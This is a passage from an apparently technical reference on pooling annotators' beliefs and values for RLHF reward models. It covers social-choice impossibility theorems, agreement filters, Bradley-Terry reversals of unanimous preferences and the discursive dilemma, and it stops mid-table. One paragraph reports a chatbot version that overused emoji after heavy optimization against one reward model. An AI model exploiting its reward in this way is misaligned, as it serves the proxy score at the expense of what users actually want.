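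Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming separate pooling. He took one fixed set of people, each with their own probabilities and utilities, and required the group to have its own probability and utility. He showed that the Pareto principle then implies that the group's probability and utility are weighted combinations of the members' (the weights may be negative, and the utility may include a constant). These requirements can be met together only in special cases.

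With two annotators, a little algebra shows why. Take a bet that yields some outcome if an event happens, and otherwise leaves things at a baseline that both annotators value at 0. If annotator *i* gives the event a probability of $p_i$ and the outcome a utility of $u_i$, the bet is worth $p_i u_i$ to that annotator. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's proof, the Pareto principle makes the group's score a weighted sum of $p_1 u_1$ and $p_2 u_2$. But the group also has to multiply its own probability by its own utility, which gives

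$$\big(w p_1 + (1-w) p_2\big)\big(v u_1 + (1-v) u_2\big)$$

Multiplying this out produces terms in $p_1 u_2$ and $p_2 u_1$, the mixed views from the table. The weighted sum contains neither term, and both disappear from the product only if *w* and *v* are both 1 or both 0. If the annotators have the same probabilities or the same utilities, the mixed terms merge with the others and the conflict goes away.

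The conclusion depends on which version of the Pareto principle the group obeys. Mongin found that if the principle covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, or only cases where everyone has a strict preference, the group has to copy one member in some way, provided that the members' probabilities or utilities are sufficiently independent. For probabilities, this means that no member's are a weighted combination of the others', with weights adding up to 1. The version for strict preferences also requires some minimal agreement among the members. Under the strong Pareto principle, the group must also prefer *x* to *y* if some members do and the rest are indifferent. Copying one member won't satisfy this, because that member may be indifferent while someone else isn't. Under the strong principle, no suitable group preference exists unless the members have identical probabilities or identical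 utilities.

Mongin noted that solutions can exist when the independence condition fails. The piano case has one if the developer adds two annotators who hold the mixed views, so that the panel has one person for each row of the table. With equal weights, the group's probability is 0.5 and it values both outcomes equally. Its score for any option is then the average of the four annotators' scores, so it never overturns a unanimous preference. But the annotators no longer agree on the original choice, because the two new ones prefer *b*.

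The developer could also ignore the annotators' reasons and average their finished scores. Response *a* would then get 0.8 and *b* would get 0.2, and this method can't violate the Pareto principle. But the result doesn't come from a single belief and set of values. In the piano case, the averaged scores match those of someone who cares more about the girl playing on if pressure backfires, and more about her giving up if it doesn't, though neither annotator has values like these. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* examines this kind of solution. The conflict disappears if the group's utilities can depend freely on which state of the world is true, but then its preferences no longer reveal its probabilities. When Mongin adds assumptions that determine the probabilities, a limited form of the impossibility returns.

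### Separate panels for facts and values

Some developers may want a panel of experts to estimate how likely each consequence is and a separate panel from the public to say how good or bad it would be. This is close to the procedure Hylland and Zeckhauser ruled out, since the group's beliefs come only from stated beliefs and its values only from stated values.

Suppose every child psychologist on one panel shares annotator 1's beliefs and values, and every parent on another panel shares annotator 2's. Everyone on both panels would prefer *a* if asked for an overall verdict. But the developer takes the probability of 0.8 from the psychologists and the preference for giving up from the parents. With those inputs, *a* scores 0.2 and *b* scores 0.8, so the pipeline recommends *b* even though everyone on both panels would reject it.

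The pipeline may still be right. If the psychologists know more about pressure, and the parents' values are the ones that should count, *b* is the better response. The parents would choose it themselves if they accepted the psychologists' estimate. Gilboa and colleagues describe a similar case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer. In the piano case too, the separate panels use information that the unanimous verdict doesn't show.

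The conflict makes such a pipeline harder to check. A natural test is whether it reproduces people's overall preferences, but it may fail on pairs where everyone agrees, even if both panels have done their jobs perfectly. If a developer kept adjusting the weights until the pipeline reproduced every unanimous preference, then given enough varied comparisons, the pipeline would tend to reflect one person's views.

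The size of the problem depends on how beliefs and values vary together. Each annotator's lead of *a* over *b* is a belief factor multiplied by a value factor. The average of these products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two factors rise and fall together. In the piano case, both averages are 0 and the covariance is 0.6, so separate pooling with equal weights loses the annotators' whole lead. If beliefs and values were unrelated across the panel, the covariance would be 0 and separate pooling would lose nothing on that comparison. A developer can estimate the covariance by asking the same people both kinds of question, but not by using two entirely separate panels.

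Value labels can also contain hidden predictions, as annotator 2's preference for giving up the piano might. The developer could then be taking a factual judgment from the panel that was supposed to supply only values. Describing the outcomes more precisely would help, but the panel would have more outcomes to rate.

Someone who collects only overall preferences doesn't have to elicit probabilities, but can't tell whether an agreement is spurious. Mongin imagines an insurer who wants advice on a new policy but doesn't know how to ask experts for probabilities, and so asks them to rank possible versions of the policy. Most developers who collect pairwise comparisons are in much the same position.

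### Limiting the Pareto principle

One response to the theorems is to keep the requirement that the group maximize expected utility and give up part of the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues defend this with the duel described earlier. In their version, each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At 85%, a duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each of them, so both want to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, and averaging their utilities makes either result worth −2, so the group prefers no duel.

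They propose that unanimity should bind the group only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's possible outcomes. Formally, if every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probability is a weighted combination of the members' probabilities and its utility is a weighted combination of theirs. For utilities, the proof relies on Harsanyi's theorem. For beliefs, it starts with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Every member is indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it, so the group must be too, and must therefore also give the event a probability of 50%. A geometric argument then extends the result to all other events.

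This repair keeps a complete ranking of the options and draws on everyone's beliefs and values. With positive weights, it also protects many more agreements than the condition covers. The pooled score is an average over every combination of one member's beliefs with any member's values, so if all those combinations favour an option, the group must favour it too. The piano agreement fails this test, which is Levi's test from the previous section, so the repair allows the result of 0.488 to 0.512.

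But the theorem by itself allows negative weights, and even allows one person to have all the weight. Brandl adds conditions, including equal treatment of all members. Under these conditions, the group has to average its members' beliefs and add up their utilities, after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. In the piano case, this rule would produce the tie.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, restrict the principle less severely. An agreement counts if some single probability would lead everyone affected to the same preference, even if nobody holds that probability. In one of their examples, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30% but is willing to put up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Either person's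 estimate would justify the deal for both. In contrast, two people who bet on the price of oil can't both expect to gain under any shared probability. The piano agreement fails the test for the same reason.

A developer can apply this test using only the annotators' utilities and preferences, without knowing their probabilities, which helps if people find those hard to state. But the test doesn't produce a complete ranking. It identifies which unanimous preferences to accept, but not what to do about the others or about pairs on which annotators disagree. It also accepts an agreement even if the only probability that would justify it lies well outside the range of the annotators' own estimates. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each member of a group could be mistaken, they could all be mistaken.

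*Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a stricter criterion from Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, which lets a planner prefer one policy to another only if it is better under every belief in the range spanned by the members' beliefs. This criterion also leaves many options unranked. With the utilities weighted 0.4 to 0.6 as before, *a* is better when the probability is below one half and *b* is better when it is above. The annotators' estimates run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the planner can't rank the two responses.

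Another approach is to require agreement on values. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) examines a version of the Pareto principle that applies only if everyone ranks the relevant outcomes in the same order. Two annotators who both want the girl to keep playing would meet this condition, even if one put the probability that pressure backfires at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. The restricted principle still forces the group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it keeps the group's beliefs within the range spanned by its members' beliefs. It does not by itself cover the harmless bargain between the annotators who compared a detailed, chatty response with a plainer one, because their tastes were opposed.

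### When annotators learn something new

Averaging probabilities causes a different problem when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates it with another version of the duel. Either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man assigns these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both men then learn that there is no better weapon.

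If the group updates its averaged probabilities using Bayes' rule, it gives the first man a 0.83 chance of being stronger. If the two men update first and the group then averages their new probabilities, the chance is 0.72. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group would favour the duel in the first case and oppose it in the second. A developer could face the same choice if a new study came out after annotators had estimated the effects of some advice. Updating the pooled estimate could lead to a different reward from asking the annotators to update their own estimates.

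Dietrich solves this by averaging utilities as before but pooling probabilities geometrically. The group multiplies its members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then gets the same result whether it pools or updates first. He proved that, if there are at least three possible states, no other rule has this property while also maximizing expected utility, responding smoothly to changes in preferences, and respecting unanimous indifference when members agree on all probabilities.

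This is a very weak form of the Pareto principle, and the new rule doesn't restore the annotators' verdict in the piano case. With the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the pooled probability is about 0.57, and *b* wins by 0.514 to 0.486.

Geometric pooling can even overturn agreements that look genuine. Suppose two annotators both want the girl to play on and both think there is a 45% chance that pressure backfires, so they both prefer *b*, which tells the parents to make her continue. Pressure might work because she comes to enjoy practising or because it becomes a habit. Annotator 1 gives these possibilities 50% and 5%, while annotator 2 gives them 5% and 50%. With equal weights, geometric pooling raises the probability that pressure backfires from 45% to about 59%, and the group switches to *a*. The probability would have stayed at 45% if the developer had treated the two ways of succeeding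 as a single outcome.

Dietrich would reply that people can reach the same probability from conflicting beliefs. That is a fair warning, but here it would be a poor reason to discard a probability that both annotators accept.

Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, suggest that the members talk to each other before anyone pools their views. In their model, each person repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of everyone's opinions until the group reaches a consensus. If the piano annotators gave each other's views the same weight as their own, a single round would leave both with a probability of 0.5 and no preference between the outcomes. Neither would then prefer *a*, so there would be no unanimous verdict to overturn. But the consensus depends on how people revise their opinions, and it requires annotators to compromise on their values as well as on the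 facts, which they may have no reason to do.

### When annotators are unsure of the probabilities

All these results assume that each annotator has an exact probability in mind. More realistically, an annotator might only be able to give a range. In economist Truman Bewley's model, such an annotator judges one option at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well at every probability in the range. Otherwise, they reserve judgment.

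Danan and colleagues found that the full Pareto principle is easier to satisfy when beliefs are ranges of probabilities. The group can give weight to everyone's values as long as at least one probability falls within all the members' ranges. Suppose annotator 1 thinks the probability that pressure backfires is between 0.4 and 0.8, and annotator 2 thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.6. The ranges overlap, so the group doesn't have to ignore anyone's values. But annotator 1 no longer clearly prefers *a*, because at a probability of 0.4 it scores 0.4 and *b* scores 0.6. Annotator 2 no longer clearly prefers *a* either. The conflict goes away because the annotators no longer agree that *a* is better, and a labelling form that forces them to pick a winner would not record this.

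Two recent papers show how fragile this solution is. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) lets people treat some probabilities as more plausible than others, and doesn't require the group's preferences to be complete or transitive. (Preferences are transitive if ranking *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* means ranking *x* above *z*.) If people's tastes are varied enough, the Pareto principle still forces the group to ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible, so overlapping ranges are no longer enough. If one annotator's best guess were 0.51 and another's 0.49, and neither had any other equally plausible guess, the group would have to ignore one of them, however similar the rest of their views were.

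*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who hold the same range of probabilities. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in another, and Bob's payoffs are reversed. Both think the probability of Ann's good state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't either, because at 0.2 he expects 10.

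The reform leaves Ann and Bob worse off by a combined 40 in either state, so a group that weighted them equally would prefer the status quo. That would violate the seemingly natural requirement that a group not call the status quo at least as good if no member will. Kurata and Nakamura proved that, when tastes vary enough, a group that follows this requirement can give weight to the values of more than one person only if those people all share a single exact probability.

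Their remedy is to apply the requirement only when members rank the relevant outcomes in the same order. Suppose the reform would gain Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and lose them 70 each in the second. Ann puts the probability of the first state between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. The reform breaks even at 0.7, so neither will say it is at least as good as the status quo. Danan and colleagues' condition would still let the group settle on 0.8 and approve the reform. Under the new condition, the group must consider at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6, where the reform has an expected loss, so it can't approve the reform.

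The same problem can arise with forms that let annotators answer "not sure". If annotators' values conflict, they may all decline to call response B at least as good as response A because each is thinking of a different situation in which A would turn out better for them. Their doubts may then give the developer no more reason to favour A than the piano annotators' agreement did.

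## What a reward model learns from labels that annotators agree on

Most developers collect only overall verdicts and fit a reward model to them, often after discarding the pairs on which annotators disagree. They don't pool beliefs and values separately, so the theorems of the previous section don't apply. But the reward model must also score responses that no annotator has compared, and if the annotators agreed for conflicting reasons, their labels give little guidance on how to score those responses.

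### The pairs that survive a filter

Take the two annotators who agreed on a detailed, chatty response although their tastes were opposed. Annotator 1's weights on detail and chattiness are (2, −1), and annotator 2's are (−1, 2). Suppose response A has *a* more units of detail than response B, and *b* more units of chattiness. (All calculations on this example are this reference's own.) Choosing A gains annotator 1 2*a* − *b* and gains annotator 2 2*b* − *a*, so both prefer A when

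$$2a > b \quad\text{and}\quad 2b > a$$

Doubling the first inequality gives 4*a* > 2*b*. Since 2*b* > *a*, it follows that 4*a* > *a*, so *a* must be positive. The same argument applies to *b*. The annotators therefore agree on A only if it is both more detailed and chattier than B, and each increase is less than twice the other.

All of these agreements are spurious, because each annotator tolerates a feature that the other wants. If the differences between responses are equally likely to point in any direction, the two annotators agree on about 20% of pairs. A filter that drops split pairs would discard the other 80% and leave a dataset with a perfect kappa of 1.

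Filters of this kind are common. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on which output was better. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on the development of a social chatbot, kept only high-consensus data for training the bot to generate images. Annotators had to agree both that an image suited that point in the conversation and that the image prompt captured the context.

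A filter can also remove real mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which preference labels to keep and which to flip. When two reward models were used together, human checkers agreed with 86% of the labels the pair kept and 92% of those it flipped, compared with 69% and 57% for a single baseline model. But a filter can't distinguish a mistake from a difference in taste, and the two annotators here haven't made any mistakes.

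### Many rewards fit the same labels

Suppose the reward model is linear too, with a weight of $w_1$ on detail and $w_2$ on chattiness. Its lead for A over B can always be rewritten in terms of the two annotators' gains:

$$w_1 a + w_2 b = s\,(2a - b) + t\,(2b - a)$$

where $s = (2w_1 + w_2)/3$ and $t = (w_1 + 2w_2)/3$. On an agreed pair both brackets are positive. If neither *s* nor *t* is negative, and at least one is above zero, the reward model ranks the pair correctly. If *s* is negative, it will get some agreed pair wrong, because there are pairs on which annotator 1 gains a lot and annotator 2 gains almost nothing. The same goes for *t*. A linear reward therefore fits every possible agreed label exactly when its weights are a non-negative combination of the annotators' weights, leaving aside the reward that is zero everywhere.

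This has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, and it likewise does not determine how much weight each annotator gets. When *s* and *t* are both 0.5, the reward weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the annotators count equally. When *s* is 1 and *t* is 0, the reward weights are (2, −1), which is annotator 1's utility. This reward fits every agreed label even though it gives annotator 2's utility no weight.

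Collecting more agreed labels won't help, because all these rewards fit the new labels too. A test set filtered the same way won't help either, since each reward would score 100% on it. The developer would need the pairs that the filter discarded, which at least show how many annotators are on each side. The developer would still have to decide how much each side should count.

### Training towards the cheaper feature

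The choice between these rewards starts to matter when we train a second model to write responses that score well. Suppose the penalty for drifting from this model's starting point is $x^2/12 + y^2/2$, where *x* is the added detail and *y* the added chattiness. The penalty for adding detail is then a sixth of the penalty for adding the same amount of chattiness.

With a reward of (0.5, 0.5), the score minus the penalty is highest at *x* = 3 and *y* = 0.5. The reward model gives this response 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for the response with one extra unit of each, which both annotators liked. Annotator 1 gains 2 × 3 − 0.5 = 5.5 from it, but annotator 2 loses 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. The reward model is consistent with every label, but training has led to a response on which the annotators would have disagreed, and the filter removed every pair on which they disagreed.

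Other rewards that fit the agreed labels lead somewhere else:

| Reward weights (detail, chattiness) | Change after training (detail, chattiness) | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | +5.5 | −2 |
| (2, −1) | (12, −1) | +25 | −14 |
| (−1, 2) | (−6, 2) | −14 | +10 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) | +1.6 | +0.4 |

The last row weights annotator 1 at 40% and annotator 2 at 60%, and it is the only row in which both gain. Both gain only when annotator 1's weight is between about 36% and 42%. A developer who trained only on agreed labels could end up in that range by luck, but the data give no basis for choosing it.

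Something similar happened to the twelfth version of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*. Its developers had two reward models, one trained on data from internal users and one on data from the public. The public model rated the new version higher 70.7% of the time, and the internal model only 43.7%. Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the bot had started to overuse emoji, which are among the easiest features to produce. The developers blame overfitting to the public data, and there is no sign that conflicting tastes played a part. Still, it shows how far two reward models can diverge when a chatbot is heavily optimized against one of them.

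### What depends on linearity

The exact range of rewards and the numbers in the table depend on the reward being linear, but the agreed labels fail to determine the balance even without that assumption. A more flexible reward model can fit these labels in even more ways. For example, a reward equal to the smaller of the two annotators' utilities also ranks every agreed pair correctly, because the response both annotators prefer has the higher utility for each of them. This reward would give the response at (3, 0.5) a score of −2.

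Whether every agreement is spurious depends on the annotators' tastes. If annotator 1 minded chattiness only beyond a certain point, some of the agreed pairs would involve no conflict. The annotators might also share a taste. If both gave accuracy a weight of 3, in addition to their opposed weights for detail and chattiness, they would agree on about 62% of pairs instead of 20%, again assuming that differences point in every direction equally often. Some of these agreements would be genuine, such as agreements on pairs that differ only in accuracy.

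The reward model would now learn something useful from the agreed labels. Every weighted average of the two annotators' weights puts 3 on accuracy, while the weight on detail can be anything from −1 to 2. Agreement fixes the shared values, relative to the total weight given to the annotators, but leaves the disputed values as open as before. A reward model trained on filtered labels could therefore be quite reliable about accuracy and arbitrary about detail, and its score on filtered test pairs wouldn't reveal the difference.

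Real annotators' preferences may not be linear in the features a reward model uses, and then there may be no linear reward that fits even the labels they agree on. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an exact test. Each label is written as a vector of feature differences, the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. A linear reward fits all the labels exactly when the vectors can't be made to sum to zero using non-negative multipliers that aren't all zero. If both annotators' preferences are linear, the labels they agree on always pass the test, because either annotator's own weights give a reward that fits them.

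### Fitting that overturns a unanimous preference

If a developer keeps the pairs that annotators disagree on, the reward model has to fit conflicting labels, and the resulting compromise can reverse preferences that every annotator shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for linear rewards and annotators with linear tastes in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They showed that fitting a reward model with Bradley–Terry, or with a broad class of similar formulas, can violate both the Pareto principle, which forbids such reversals, and pairwise majority consistency, even if every annotator ranks every response. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that matches the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and the model is able to produce it.

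Their proof begins with three responses, P, Q and R, with feature values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them P, Q, R and everyone else ranks them in reverse. If the majority is two-thirds, the fitted weights are about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second, on this reference's calculation. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of R has very slightly less of the first feature and an even smaller amount more of the second. Everyone prefers this copy to R, but the reward model ranks R higher because it mostly responds to the first feature. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out a wrong value in the printed proof, which can be corrected without losing the result.)

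Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. A large lead on a disputed pair increases the loss because it contradicts some of the labels, so disputes limit how large the weights can grow. Within that limit, the weights mostly reflect differences that are large or frequent. The difference between R and its copy is too small to have much influence.

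Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto principle can also fail for more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They conjecture that it can fail for transformers too. The principle holds if the reward model can give each response any score. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by Borda count, which is the share of annotators who prefer a response to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. However, such a reward model would learn nothing about new responses.

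An agreement filter removes the disputes that limit the weights. In the linear model, a reward can then fit all the agreed labels at once, so the filter ensures the Pareto principle holds on the training pairs. But it also discards the evidence about how to balance the annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy found that, in theory, this evidence can be kept if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and cover all directions evenly. A linear reward then respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs outside the data, although it can still fail pairwise majority consistency.

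In practice, such reversals seem uncommon. Nasipuri and colleagues used a public dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They sampled 500 of these rankings at a time and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward, which reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which uses linear programming to penalise reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%.

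### Is a reversal always a defect?

Ge and colleagues describe the Pareto principle as a basic requirement, and Nasipuri and colleagues count every reversal of a unanimous preference as a violation. Mongin's argument calls both views into question, because a developer isn't obliged to follow a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting reasons.

The overturned pair in Ge and colleagues' proof is an example of spurious unanimity, although they don't discuss it in those terms. The majority prefers P to a near-copy with slightly less of the first feature and the same amount of the second, so the majority must like the first feature. The minority prefers the near-copy, so it must dislike that feature. When both groups prefer the copy of R, the majority accepts a small loss of the first feature for the sake of the second, while the minority likes having less of the first.

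That doesn't justify the reward model's ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting reversed the preference because the difference was small, regardless of the annotators' reasons. It can reverse harmless agreements in the same way. In Hollender and Kraiczy's polynomial example, one group cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. The response that everyone prefers has more of both, and nobody objects to either, but it gets the lower reward. Even when the agreement is spurious, a developer who rewards R over its copy chooses a response that every annotator likes less, and should have a reason for doing so.

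Ge and colleagues' remedy errs in the other direction, preserving spurious agreements along with genuine ones. Their rule starts from the Copeland method, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in majority votes. It then picks the closest ranking that a linear reward can produce without overturning any unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both of their requirements. A better requirement would cover only agreements whose reasons don't conflict, but the developer couldn't check it from rankings of the agreed pairs alone.

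### When majority preferences survive

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well in practice, even though it can violate such basic requirements, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score, then Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also gives the top score to any response that beats all the others.

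This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If 60% of the public would prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator will prefer B 40% of the time, and the reward model will reproduce that label. The Pareto principle can also still fail. If the labels form a cycle, with the first response beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first, the reward model gives all three the same reward, even though every label comparing the first two favours the first.

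For developers who do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing those labels with the majority label before fitting. If every annotator ranks every response, the result matches the Copeland ranking and satisfies both the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues had already shown that for linear rewards, any linear rule that uses only majority preferences will violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

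Neither condition lets the developer separate genuine from spurious unanimity. With one annotator per pair, there is no second annotator whose reasons could conflict with the first's. Majority labels make a 3–0 vote look the same as a 2–1 vote, so the developer can't tell which preferences were unanimous, let alone why.

### Sets of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train a set of weighted reward models instead of a single one. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should too. They call the set pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of models matches the share of annotators on every pair. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general unless P equals NP, but they prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated. The number of models needed grows in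 inverse proportion to the permitted average squared error.

The first reward model in a set is trained on the annotators' vote shares, and each later one is trained on the errors that remain, up to eight models. The four datasets tested, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, have several annotators or model-based scores per pair. On new prompts, two to four models were often enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward model could, even one that always picked the majority's choice. The models also ranked new responses quite differently. On MultiPref, one pair of models had a rank correlation of −0.33, so they tended to put responses in opposite orders.

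Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to exposing spurious unanimity. In the two-feature example, a set containing each annotator's own utility with equal weight is perfectly calibrated on every pair. Both models would give a higher score to the response that is more detailed and chattier. But a developer could also score a response that is more detailed without being chattier. Only one model would score it higher, which would reveal the conflict behind the agreement.

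This works only if the developer keeps the split pairs. On agreed pairs alone, annotator 1's utility is already perfectly calibrated, so a second model would be unnecessary. Even with the split pairs, a calibrated set of models may not correspond to the actual annotators because, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same vote shares. If half the annotators prefer more detail in one pair and half prefer a chattier tone in another, the shares don't show whether these are the same people. The developer could narrow down the possibilities by recording who gave each label and having the same annotators judge related pairs.

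The piano case is harder because the annotators disagree about what the advice will do. A reward model that scores only the responses does not represent their beliefs separately, so two models, each trained on one annotator's labels, could give the advice the same score even though the annotators disagree about its effects.

### When several responses are acceptable

A preference label also doesn't record whether the annotator would have accepted either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where people can reasonably give different answers to even a simple question such as when the country became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A reward model that has to favour one date will treat the other as worse.

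Chua and colleagues drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to turn them into prompts. Three models each responded to every prompt. Three participants judged whether each response was acceptable, rather than choosing a favourite, and briefly explained why. After removing incoherent prompts and incomplete sets of ratings, the researchers had 107 prompts and 963 ratings from 20 participants. In 625 of those ratings, the participant accepted the response.

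At least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three participants on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), and to all three on 23. The responses in positions A, B and C were almost equally acceptable, with majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Picking only the most accepted response for each prompt made A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C. Some of A's apparent lead may also be due to tie-breaking, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted response.

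The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they rated. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, this reference calculates that about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, and about 18% would have had two or more with unanimous support, compared with the 21% observed. Chua and colleagues point out that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to side with the majority, but most responses had majority support, so accepting a response usually meant agreeing with the majority. The written explanations are more persuasive. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

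In the study, participants found more than one response acceptable in 70% of the 321 cases where a participant judged a prompt. If they had been asked for a favourite, the labels would still have contained a winner. Suppose all three slightly preferred the pragmatic answer but were also happy with the other one. The developer would see the same unanimous preference as if all three had found the other answer unacceptable, and nothing in the labels would limit how far apart the reward model could score the two answers.

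## How majority votes on criteria overturn a unanimous verdict

A developer who wants to know the annotators' reasons can take the majority label on each criterion and let the rubric turn the pooled labels into a verdict. Anyone can then see why a response passed. But a response can pass in this way even though every annotator failed it, and this can happen even when all of them accept the rubric. (The rubric examples and calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

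### The discursive dilemma

The legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager found a milder form of the problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges see the case as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
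| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court that votes directly on damages will let the defendant off by two votes to one, but if it votes on the two issues and then applies the law, the defendant will have to pay. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that voting on damages respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem to any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, and called it the discursive dilemma. A developer faces it when choosing whether to pool judgments across criteria or across annotators first.

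List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, asked whether some method other than majority voting could avoid the inconsistency. They considered a group that has to judge at least two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its negation. The group must accept each statement or its negation, never accept both, and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. The method must also meet three conditions:

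- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of judgments that rational individuals could hold.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if people swap judgments with each other.
- **Systematicity:** if exactly the same people accept two statements, the group treats both statements alike.

List and Pettit proved that no method satisfies all of these requirements.

A proof for three people takes only a few lines. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's answer depends only on how many people accept a statement. Because the group must accept either a statement or its negation, but not both, exactly one of the counts 1 and 2 leads to acceptance, as does exactly one of 0 and 3. If 2 led to acceptance, the group in the contract case would accept both claims and reject their combination. So the group must accept a statement when one person accepts it and reject it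 when two people do.

Now suppose that 3 votes are enough for the group to accept a claim and 0 votes aren't. If one judge accepts only the first claim, another accepts only the second, and the last accepts neither, the group accepts both claims but rejects the combination, which has no supporters. Suppose instead that 0 votes are enough and 3 aren't. If everyone accepts the first claim and one judge also accepts the second, the group accepts the combination but rejects the first claim. Every possibility ends in a contradiction.

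The theorem does not apply to a rubric, because a rubric gives up systematicity. The group votes only on the criteria and derives the verdict from them, so its judgments are always consistent, but the derived verdict may differ from the majority's. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) does not find this very paradoxical, since a group that takes reasons into account should expect them to change some of its decisions. He is concerned instead with cases where no one in the group supports the derived verdict.

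### A verdict that nobody supports

Nehring's example is a negligence case. A defendant must pay damages if they had a duty to take care, behaved negligently, and caused the damage by doing so.

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

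A majority of the judges accepts each premise, so the court awards damages that all three would deny. List and Pettit had already described the same pattern in a workplace where every employee opposes giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, even though a majority accepts each reason for doing so. Nehring went further and worked out when a group can avoid this pattern.

The contract case can't produce a reversal like this. Any two majorities share at least one member, who accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion. With three premises, each pair of majorities still overlaps, but there may be nobody in all three.

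Rubrics often ask for most of the criteria instead of all of them. Suppose a response passes if it meets at least three of four criteria, and three annotators label it like this:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Score | Verdict |
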